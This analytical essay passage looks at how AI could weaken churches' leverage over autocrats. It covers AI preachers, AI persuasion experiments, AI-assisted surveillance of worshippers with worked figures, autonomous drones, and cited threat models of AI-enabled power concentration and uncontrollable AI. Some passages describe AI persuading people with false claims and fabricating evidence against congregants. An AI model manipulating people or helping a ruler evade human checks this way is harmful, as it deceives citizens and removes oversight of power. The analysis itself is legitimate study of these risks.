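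The second study, at a Taoist temple in Singapore, dealt with both problems. The researchers chose at random whether a robot or a human would preach each day, and both delivered the same sermon. The 239 visitors who took part gave less money after hearing the robot. They were also less willing to hand out flyers for the temple or pass on the sermon's message, though these effects were small. They rated the temple itself as less credible on the robot's days.

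In the third study, 274 people recruited online, nearly all of them presumably Christian, read a sermon written by one of the researchers. Those who believed an AI program wrote it expected to feel less committed to their church after hearing it than those who believed a preacher wrote it (5.41 versus 6.41 on a ten-point scale). They also rated the supposed author as less credible (4.40 versus 7.55). Since everyone read the same text, better writing alone would probably not close these gaps.

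These are early results about small sums, and the researchers measured them within minutes of a sermon. Mindar also gives the same 25-minute talk every time, so it is a poor guide to how people would respond to a chatbot that can remember their divorce and ask about their children. But credibility seems to matter for chatbots too. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends Church teaching, launched a chatbot in the form of a priest called Father Justin. Catholics objected, and within days the organisation removed the character's title and clerical collar.

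An autocrat might like AI clergy, who would never criticise him and whom he could update overnight. If the experiments by Jackson and colleagues are a fair guide, worshippers would trust such clergy less and donate less. That would help a ruler who wants the church to empty, but it would make the church's blessing worth little to a ruler who wants it. A house church whose pastor is in prison has to choose between an AI sermon and no new sermon, and Jackson and colleagues did not test that comparison.

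Chatbots could also replace some private conversations with clergy. A believer could ask a chatbot at any hour whether her religion allows her to lie to the police, but the company that runs it may keep her question. A government that licenses chatbots could influence the answer.

### Automation and religious decline

Automation may also make people less religious even when no machine preaches to them. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues (2023) argue that people turn to religion partly for help with illness, money and other problems beyond their control. If machines appear able to solve these problems, people may feel less need to pray about them.

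The researchers first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using surveys of about two million people. The share who called religion an important part of daily life fell by about 3 per cent a decade in countries with many industrial robots, but barely changed in countries with few. They found a similar pattern across 110 American metropolitan areas. They controlled for income and population in both comparisons, and for access to electricity and mobile phones in the international one.

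The researchers then studied individuals. In a New Zealand survey that ran from 2009 to 2020, people whose jobs involved much more programming than average had 45 per cent lower odds of believing in God, mostly because different kinds of people go into different jobs. When the researchers compared the same people at different times, the odds ratio was 0.98, where 1 would mean no link. At an Indonesian factory that was introducing AI, the 238 employees studied tended to report weaker religious feeling and practice the more they were exposed to it. Finally, 1,400 people read about recent advances in either AI or other sciences, and those who read about AI reported less religious conviction afterwards.

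Of the five studies, only the experiment can show cause and effect directly, and it measured a brief reaction to a few paragraphs. The comparisons of countries, American cities and New Zealanders rely on loose stand-ins for AI. Industrial robots are very different from chatbots, and few web developers in 2010 worked with anything most people would now call AI. The Indonesian study measured employees' exposure to AI directly, but only at one factory and over three weeks. A decline of 3 per cent a decade is also small compared with other changes. Mass attendance in Poland, for example, fell by more than six percentage points a decade between 1982 and 2024.

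Jackson and colleagues also report that religious people view automation less favourably than others do. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Is AI Making People Less Religious?*, Jackson expects religious polarisation to grow, which could leave churches with fewer but more committed members. Iannaccone's model suggests that such churches might be more close-knit and harder to infiltrate. But they would also have fewer members in the army, the civil service and power stations.

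### The claim that AI isolates people

People may stop coming to church before they lose their faith. Hartzog and Silbey, law professors at Boston University, argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) that AI used as intended erodes expertise, cuts short decision-making and isolates people from each other. They call current AI systems a death sentence for civic institutions.

Hartzog and Silbey argue that chatbots can isolate people by flattering them and adapting to their preferences. People who spend much of their time with such chatbots get less practice in dealing with others who disagree with them. Members of institutions need this practice because they have to argue, accept decisions they dislike and keep working together. Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey of people who had received useless AI-generated work from a colleague, in which 42 per cent came to see the colleague as less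 trustworthy. The survey is evidence that such work annoys colleagues, but not that it makes institutions collapse. Their main examples are law, universities, journalism and democracy, so applying the argument to churches is an inference.

A widow in a parish might talk to a chatbot at midnight instead of phoning a friend from the choir, and so never hear that the friend's son is in prison. In the earlier example, suppose 20 of the 60 committed members find company elsewhere and cut their contribution from 10 hours to 4. The average falls from 10 to 8. Subtracting 2 for the burden of the rules leaves each remaining member with 6, less than the 6.4 she had before the church became strict. Some of the other 40 may then cut back too, and the congregation could collapse even though nobody has stopped believing.

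Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, wrote a reply with drafting help from the chatbot Claude. Paul Horwitz reviews both papers in *Robby the Robot vs. the Little Platoons* (2026) for Jotwell, an online law journal. He says Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with idealised institutions rather than real ones. Someone who can't afford a lawyer must choose between imperfect help from AI and no help. Likewise, the widow's village may not have had a priest for years, and the choir may have disbanded.

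Horwitz has a different objection, that people had been losing respect for institutions and their rules long before generative AI, which may only be speeding up that loss. In *How Generative AI is destroying society*, Marcus praises the paper but thinks its criticism applies to current generative systems rather than to every possible kind of AI.

Perlman seems right that the effect depends on what AI replaces, and Horwitz's point fits the Polish and Philippine churches, whose attendance had been falling for decades. Hartzog and Silbey have identified a plausible way for institutions to weaken, but the evidence doesn't support calling AI a death sentence for them. A church also has an advantage over an office because its members come together partly to be with each other. Using AI to translate sermons or keep accounts doesn't have to reduce that.

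### Out-persuading the experts

A ruler could also use AI to change believers' minds directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well AI persuades, from four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a position on one of ten British policy issues from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, without being told which, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

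The human opponents included roughly the top 10 per cent of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers compared each effect with that of a chat about a non-political subject.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in percentage points | AI's lead over them, in percentage points |
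|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching didn't close the gap. The debaters could practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They did slightly better afterwards, but the improvement could have been due to chance.

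The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Normally it produced 294 words per reply almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation normally and about 12 when restricted. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

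In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect on attitudes was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the human persuaders still had a detectable effect on donations.

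### Would it work on religious commitments?

A person's view on a policy issue is usually easier to change than a faith they have held since childhood. Over periods of up to 11 years, only about 17 per cent of people in the New Zealand survey ever changed their answer about whether they believed in God. Leaving a church, unlike changing one's mind about a tax, may mean losing friends and upsetting parents. A believer also returns to her congregation on Sunday, where people she has known for years can answer what a stranger told her. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom people know and trust.

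There are reasons not to be too confident about this. Of the participants who initially opposed a position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which people can hold strongly. The effect was still detectable two months later. Nobody knows what hundreds of conversations over several years would do, and many people now talk to chatbots that often.

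It may be enough for a ruler to persuade believers that the bishop's figures on prison deaths are wrong, that the pastor kept the building fund, or that Monday's vigil will turn violent, without turning them into atheists. AI did well in the experiments on factual claims like these, and a ruler could use true or false ones. The effect is short-lived, but that may not matter, because a government that wants to keep people away from a vigil needs them to hesitate only until it is over. In the Leipzig example, making 50 people slightly more cautious kept the crowd from growing past 30.

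A government that wants to persuade worshippers with a chatbot first has to get them to talk to it. Participants in the experiments were paid to talk for 15 minutes, and few worshippers would talk that long to a chatbot run by the interior ministry. A government would probably have to work through chatbots that people already use for other things. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies and governments that control the most persuasive systems could decide which positions those systems argue for. A banned church could also use AI to persuade people, but it would need a system the government couldn't alter or cut off.

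AI could also be used to damage members' trust in each other. The Stasi spread false rumours that particular activists were informers, which took officers time and some knowledge of the group. AI could fabricate a convincing private message, or a recording of a deacon speaking to the police, for every congregation in a country. Members who had known the deacon for twenty years might dismiss the evidence, but newer members might stop coming.

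### Ten million worshippers and two thousand organisers

Until recently, governments usually had too few staff to watch a whole church. Suppose a country has 10 million worshippers, of whom 2,000 organise protests, hide fugitives or carry messages between cities. Suppose also that software searches everyone's phone, travel and payment records, finds 99 per cent of those 2,000, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else.

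It would flag 1,980 organisers and about 100,000 other people. Fewer than 2 per cent of those flagged would be organisers, because there are so many more ordinary worshippers. If each person took an officer 40 hours to investigate, investigating everyone would take nearly 2,300 officers a year, and much of the list would be out of date by the time they finished. The Stasi, with its staff of 91,000, might have found that many officers, but most governments couldn't spare them for one church.

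Advanced AI could do much of this second stage. It could read each flagged person's messages, compare them with the person's movements, and write a summary for an officer. If this review keeps 95 per cent of the real organisers, the result depends on how many of the other flagged people it wrongly keeps.

| List | Organisers | Other worshippers | Share of names that are right | Officers needed for a year |
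|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first search | 1,980 | 99,980 | 1.9% | 2,266 |
| After a review that wrongly keeps 2% | 1,881 | 2,000 | 48% | 86 |
| After a review that wrongly keeps 20% | 1,881 | 19,996 | 8.6% | 486 |

With the better review, 86 officers could investigate everyone left on the list. Assuming $1 per person, reviewing all 102,000 would cost about $100,000, so the government could repeat it every month.

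The last row may be more realistic. The people the first search wrongly flags are likely to be those who behave like organisers, such as choir leaders and women who drive many parishioners to hospital, so a second program that reads the same records could easily flag them too. The starting figure of 99 per cent is also generous, because the police know only the organisers they have already caught, and more careful ones may behave differently.

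Even the first list would be good enough for a mass text warning like the one a government might send to suspected donors. An organiser would have a 99 per cent chance of receiving it and an ordinary worshipper only a 1 per cent chance, so organisers would have good reason to stop. About 100,000 innocent worshippers would also receive the warning, and it might anger them.

### Meeting without phones

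Believers can leave their phones at home. Ten people who meet in a kitchen, pay for nothing and write nothing down leave little data for software to analyse. Chinese cities offer rewards to neighbours who report such meetings, which suggests that the meetings are still hard to detect. Automated monitoring may also harm friendships less than human informers do. Members who suspect an informer among them have to stop talking or stop coming, whereas they can keep meeting if they only need to put away their phones.

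Leaving phones behind is only a partial defence. If the same ten phones sit unused every Thursday evening, that pattern could reveal a meeting, though members can vary the day or lend a phone to a teenager. More importantly, meeting this way works best for small groups. A courier on a train can take a day to deliver a message that used to take a second, and she can't tell a million people about a march. Careful believers might still trust each other but lose the ability to act together across the country.

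### When repression strengthens commitment

Repression can also raise the average commitment of a religious group's members by driving out the half-hearted, even if no one who stays becomes more devout. In Iannaccone's terms, a government that punishes churchgoers demands a sacrifice from them on the church's behalf. Many half-hearted members probably left for this reason in the East German region of Anhalt. Clergy who endure repression can also gain credibility, and the murder of Popiełuszko brought hundreds of thousands of people to his funeral.

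The effect has limits. Severe repression left the Orthodox Church in the Soviet Union too weak to oppose anyone. In East Germany, the churches lost far more members to threats against teenagers' university places than to prison. Officials applied those threats fairly crudely, but with detailed records and cheap automated review, a government could look for the smallest threat likely to work on each person, such as the loss of a shop licence or a daughter's place at a good school. Many of those people would probably give in without telling anyone why, leaving their congregations without a martyr.

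## Whether a ruler with AI would still need believers' cooperation

Even if a congregation resisted all these threats, the ruler might no longer care what it did. The invented highland church was independent but had no leverage, because none of its members worked at the gas terminal. AI could put other churches in the same position, including those whose members now run the terminals and guard the palaces.

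### Why rulers have needed people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that states have served people's interests partly because states couldn't function without people. Governments needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight, and the sociologist Charles Tilly traced the growth of more responsive institutions to that need. An autocrat no longer has to fear losing an election, but even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services, and they can refuse an order or stand aside while someone else overthrows the government.

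If AI did most of this work, a government could fund itself from taxes on AI companies and keep order with machines. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, and Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call a similar idea the "intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises the idea that rulers who get their wealth from minerals have less reason to educate people or leave them free, and that automation could give the rulers of advanced economies the same independence from their people. Iran under the Shah shows a limit of this comparison, because he had oil income but still needed oil workers.

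*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a drift that nobody has to plan. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied the deliberate version, in which a small group uses AI to seize power without the many helpers a coup now requires. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes several ways this could happen. Developers might train military AI to obey a head of state rather than the law, or secretly make it loyal to themselves, or someone might hack it. An autocrat is already head of state, so he would need only the first, and he could order it openly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which cites the work on coups, warns that a dictator could build an army and police force of robots that always obey him and suppress uprisings.

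These are arguments from history and incentives. No state has yet tried to govern without its people's cooperation, so nobody has observed the result.

### A simple model

Suppose a church demands something from a ruler, and its members will stop cooperating if he refuses. Let *s* be the share of people who would stop, *v* the value to him of everyone's cooperation, and *c* what it would cost him to concede. He yields when

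*s* × *v* > *c*

Let *s* be the share of people who would stop cooperating if the ruler refused the church's demand, *v* the value to him of everyone's cooperation, and *c* what he would lose by giving in. If *s* is 0.3, *v* is 100 and *c* is 20, he would lose 30 by refusing, so he gives in. If automation then cuts *v* to 40, he would lose only 12 by refusing, and he can hold out. The church now has less leverage over him, even though its members' faith, its bishops and its money are unchanged.

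The share of people the church needs to refuse is *c* divided by *v*, which rises from 20 per cent to 50 per cent in this example. Once *v* falls below 20, the ruler can hold out even if everyone refuses.

The church would be able to win small concessions for longer than large ones. If the ruler loses only 2 by freeing twenty prisoners, then with *v* at 40 the church needs the support of just 5 per cent of people. A bishop might therefore still get prisoners freed with a telephone call long after his church could no longer force an election.

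Automation could also change *c*, what the ruler loses by conceding. A government that AI had made rich could raise pensions at little cost, so material demands might become easier to win. But a ruler who lost an election would have to hand over an army of machines as well as the office. If that raised *c* from 20 to 40, the ruler would refuse to concede even if *v* stayed at 100.

### Strikers, soldiers and vote counters

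People are not interchangeable, although the model so far assumes they are. In Poland, Iran and the Philippines, a fairly small number of workers, soldiers and clerks could do a ruler far more damage than everyone else. The next table divides the same 100 points among four groups, using invented numbers.

| Group | Value of its cooperation | Share who would stop | Cost to the ruler | Value after some automation | Cost after some automation |
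|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in energy, ports and transport | 40 | 40% | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| Soldiers and police | 35 | 20% | 7 | 20 | 4 |
| Officials and vote counters | 15 | 40% | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Everyone else | 10 | 10% | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Total | 100 | | 30 | 40 | 10.5 |

If the ruler still loses 20 by conceding, he can now ignore all four groups together. The church could still force him to concede, but more than two-thirds of the soldiers and police would have to refuse their orders, up from a fifth.

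A ruler also doesn't have to automate the whole economy to depend less on believers. He can start with the jobs in which a refusal to cooperate would hurt him most, and leave jobs like teaching and baking to people. If believers are concentrated in one industry, he can start there.

Solidarity's strikers and Iran's oil workers had leverage because the state could not quickly replace them. AI might run a refinery's control room, but someone still has to replace a cracked valve. AI could also weaken a strike by guiding soldiers or inexperienced replacements through unfamiliar jobs. The guidance wouldn't have to be very good, because the state might outlast strikers who had no wages even if the refinery ran at half its usual output.

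Soldiers matter most when people try to obstruct the ruler. A crowd that blocks a highway harms him even if he needs nothing from anyone in it. He needs somebody to clear the road, as Marcos needed his marines.

### Weapons in late 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six Russian drones with no radio link to an operator flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. One drone's software selected a target, most likely propane tanks, but the drone missed and exploded beside an apartment building, killing three people. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that investigators found a consumer minicomputer, sold from $249, inside two of the drones. Kateryna Bondar, of a Washington research institute, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians.

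Such attacks are still unusual. Normally a person picks the target, and software guides the drone for the last few seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link. In September, a weapons specialist judged in Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) that drones with AI functions were a small percentage of the millions both sides had used. He thought a battlefield with hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones was plausible within a few years.

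Ground robots matter more to a ruler who wants to hold a street. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August (Meanwhile in Ukraine, *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy*, 2026). President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in April that robots and drones had captured a Russian position without infantry (News Anyway, *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges*, 2026). When Ukraine launched a larger robot attack, Russian drones defeated the robots (Axe, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, 2026).

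One Ukrainian corps wants unmanned systems to replace about a third of its frontline troops by the end of 2026. Mint's *Unmanned frontline*, relaying Reuters, adds that human soldiers are still needed because robots cannot move well enough and factories cannot make enough of them. In *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War*, the analyst Mick Ryan calls this the first generation of robotic ground combat, in which robots work alongside soldiers.

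People still control many of these machines from a distance and could refuse to use them, but a ruler would need fewer such people. In January Chinese state television showed one soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones, though nobody has independently verified this. At that ratio, 40 operators could control as many drones as there were armed men waiting in Leipzig on 9 October 1989. A ruler could choose 40 people himself and pay them well. They would also see the crowd on a screen, so no relative or bishop could walk up and plead with them.

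But controlling a crowd is different from fighting an army. A drone that can recognise a tank still can't arrest a priest or carry a nun off the road. With today's weapons, a ruler could probably use far fewer people to attack a crowd than Marcos needed, but he would still need police to govern the city afterwards. Killing protesters can also make a revolt larger, as it did in Romania in 1989.

International law offers little protection. In November 2026 the members of a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and experts will recommend whether it should be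 binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Because the convention applies to armed conflicts and not to riots, even a binding protocol might not cover a ruler who sent drones against demonstrators in his own capital.

Some democracies may also relax their limits on military AI. British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that a human always choose the target, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026).

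### Offices and vote counts

Office work is easier to automate than policing because most of it already takes place on computers. Australia's welfare debt scheme, known as Robodebt, automated such work with fairly simple software. Poor people who received its debt notices had to prove them wrong. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that this made objecting almost impossible, and that ministers could continue a disastrous policy long after complaints would have overwhelmed a human bureaucracy.

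A clerk who sends out a hundred wrong notices may tell a superior, a reporter or a priest, but software can send half a million without anyone in the office seeing the people affected. This makes it harder for a church to learn what the state is doing, and leaves fewer officials who might refuse to do it. Australia's government eventually had to set up a Royal Commission into Robodebt, its automated scheme that issued wrong debt notices. Australia had courts and a free press, and an autocrat's subjects would find it harder to get such an inquiry.

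The ruler could suffer too. *The Chancellor Trap* suggests that a ruler who gets all his information through automated systems may lose control to them. A church that can still speak freely would be one of his few independent sources of bad news. This gives him a reason to listen to the bishops, though most autocrats have always had that reason and few have acted on it.

Machines can count votes without advanced AI, and the Philippines has used them in national elections since 2010. A ruler who altered the totals inside such a system would need a few programmers to keep quiet, but he would no longer depend on a hall full of tabulators who might walk out. Volunteers could still stand at polling stations and add up the local results, as Namfrel's did. The ruler would have to discredit their figures or keep them away, and keeping them away would again require police.

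### The people who run the machines

A ruler with AI would still need people to build and repair the machines and hold the passwords, and some of them might be believers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reviews research on how authoritarian rulers use institutions to appease the elite while repressing everyone else. Automation might make repression easier and appeasement more important, since the ruler would depend more on each remaining engineer or general.

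If a ruler with AI still needs some people's cooperation, how much that helps a church depends on how easily he can replace each of them. Suppose 50 technicians run his machines, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing an order to attack a crowd. If he needs all 50, the chance that at least one refuses is about 64 per cent. If any 40 can do the job, more than 10 would have to refuse to stop him, and the chance of that is practically zero.

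The second result assumes that the technicians decide separately, but a church can get people to refuse together. If 15 of the 50 go to the same parish and trust the same priest, one sermon might leave the ruler with only 35. A ruler who foresees this can hire from several faiths or exclude believers altogether. He can also watch 50 people far more closely than an army of 300,000, and make them so rich that they would lose a great deal if he fell.

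This objection is sound, but it gives more reason to think that insiders would keep their leverage than that churches would. Engineers and generals who turn on a ruler usually have their own ambitions, as Enrile and Ramos did.

### Foreign suppliers

An autocrat who replaced his police with machines would depend less on his own people and more on foreigners, because few countries can make advanced chips. The minicomputers in the Zaporizhzhia drones, for example, came from the American company Nvidia, which says it does not sell them in Russia, although resellers do.

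Foreign companies can withhold technology that a ruler depends on. In February 2026 SpaceX cut off satellite terminals that Russian troops had been using without permission. According to Hindustan Times, the Russians then relied more heavily on networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. The cut-off evidently hurt them, but these networks were a partial substitute. Cheap parts are hard to keep from anyone, and a ruler can stockpile them. It would be easier to deny him the large data centres that the most capable AI needs, or the right to use someone else's.

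A transnational hierarchy might have more influence here than a local bishop. A pope can ask foreign governments not to supply a ruler who shoots at crowds, and foreign Catholics can press for the same. But a ruler whose supplier is another autocrat may hear no complaints.

### Rulers who want approval

Some rulers want to be legitimate, whether or not it helps them govern. They may believe in God, or care what their family's priest says about them. Pinochet's churchgoing and Imelda Marcos's late-night visit to the bishops may have been signs of this desire for legitimacy.

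The model can include this as an extra loss, *m*, that the ruler suffers when the church condemns him. He then yields when *s* × *v* + *m* is greater than *c*. With *v* at 40, he loses 12 from the believers' refusal, which isn't enough to make him yield. If the church's condemnation adds a loss of 10, the total is 22, and he yields. Automation doesn't reduce *m*, because *m* depends on his conscience or vanity rather than his need for workers.

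It is hard to tell how large *m* has been in practice. Marcos also had practical reasons to fear the bishops' verdict, and Pinochet's piety didn't stop the DINA. A ruler can also find clergy who will praise him, and then decide that theirs is the true faith. At best, *m* gives a church influence over some rulers, and that influence may disappear when a less devout successor takes over.

### Slow adoption and angry citizens

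In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the danger worse but none that holds it back, and so describes a society that slides into disaster without real opposition. He expects people to organise against AI and countries to adopt it at different speeds. A church that led protests against robot police would be an example of the opposition he thinks *Gradual Disempowerment* leaves out.

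Expert forecasts allow for a long delay before AI can do all human work. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but gave the same chance for all human occupations only by 2116. The questions are similar, so the gap between the answers suggests that neither date is very reliable.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI adoption will be slow. They argue that competition will push governments and companies to adopt it, and that those who refuse will lose out to those who don't. The Ukrainian figures give this some support, since robot missions more than tripled in seven months under the pressure of war. An autocrat who fears his own army may feel similar pressure. The objection is therefore stronger for the economy as a whole than for the security services.

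*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure. The threat of prison deters people but not software, so a regime may be unable to control its AI systems. The regime would also have many redundant and angry citizens.

The second point changes the model, because *s* can rise while *v* falls. If partial automation has lowered *v* to 70, but 60 per cent of people are now ready to refuse, the ruler faces a loss of 42 and is in more danger than before he began. If *v* is 40, the loss is 24, and he still gives in. If *v* is 15, he could ignore even a unanimous refusal. The most dangerous period for him might therefore be the middle of the transition, when he has put many believers out of work but still needs many of the rest.

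Uncontrollable AI would be a problem for the ruler, but it would not help a church. A ruler who has dismissed the people who might disobey him has nobody left to restrain his AI systems if they disobey. But systems that turned on him would have no particular reason to follow religious leaders instead.

### Machines that refuse

Developers could build AI systems to refuse some orders, which might restore part of the check that conscripts and clerks once provided. An AI system used by a whole police force might refuse more reliably than people do, because every copy would behave in much the same way.

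A dispute in the United States in early 2026 shows how a government may respond when an AI company restricts the use of its models. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered his department to designate the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement, with limits that looked similar but that Transformer judged thin.

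If an elected government can put this much pressure on a company, an autocrat could put even more on one in his own country. He could also use a model whose developer had set no limits, or pay engineers to remove them. For some jobs, a program that can't refuse would be enough. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently ran a narrow program trained to recognise a certain kind of object, and such a program can't consider whether an attack is legal.

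A machine that refuses unlawful orders would not be enough to check an autocrat, because he makes the law. Chile's courts, for example, seldom ruled Pinochet's arrests unlawful. To protect people like the Vicariate's clients, a system would need some standard beyond national law, such as a ban on attacking unarmed people. Somebody outside the ruler's control would have to choose that standard and keep him from changing it.

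### If automation were nearly complete

Suppose the ruler needs almost nobody's cooperation, and *v* is 5. Slow adoption of AI no longer offers protection, because the adoption has already happened. Public anger doesn't help much either, since he would lose only 5 even in a general strike. A church could still win a concession worth less than 5 to him, such as a prisoner's release.

The other objections still partly hold. A few people would still hold the passwords, the ruler might still fear God, and he might still need foreign chips or use AI that its foreign makers had trained to refuse him. Dependence on foreign suppliers seems the strongest of these objections, at least for a country that can't make its own chips, because a chip factory takes years to build, while he could replace a disloyal engineer in a day.

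None of these checks requires millions of believers. A bishop would have more reason to win over one engineer than to gather a large crowd, and a papal envoy might achieve more in the supplier's capital than in the ruler's. Foreign help could also weaken over time. Catholics abroad can press their governments partly because those governments need their votes, taxes and work, and they would have less influence if automation went as far in their own countries.

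A ruler who still needs people but expects to need fewer of them each year can promise an election now and cancel it later, when crowds can no longer threaten his rule. Gomułka made peace with the Polish Church in 1956 and was pressuring it again within a few years, even though he still needed Polish workers. A church that still has leverage would do better to ask for something the ruler couldn't easily take back, such as a mostly human army, or a requirement that he share control of the army's machines with people he can't dismiss.
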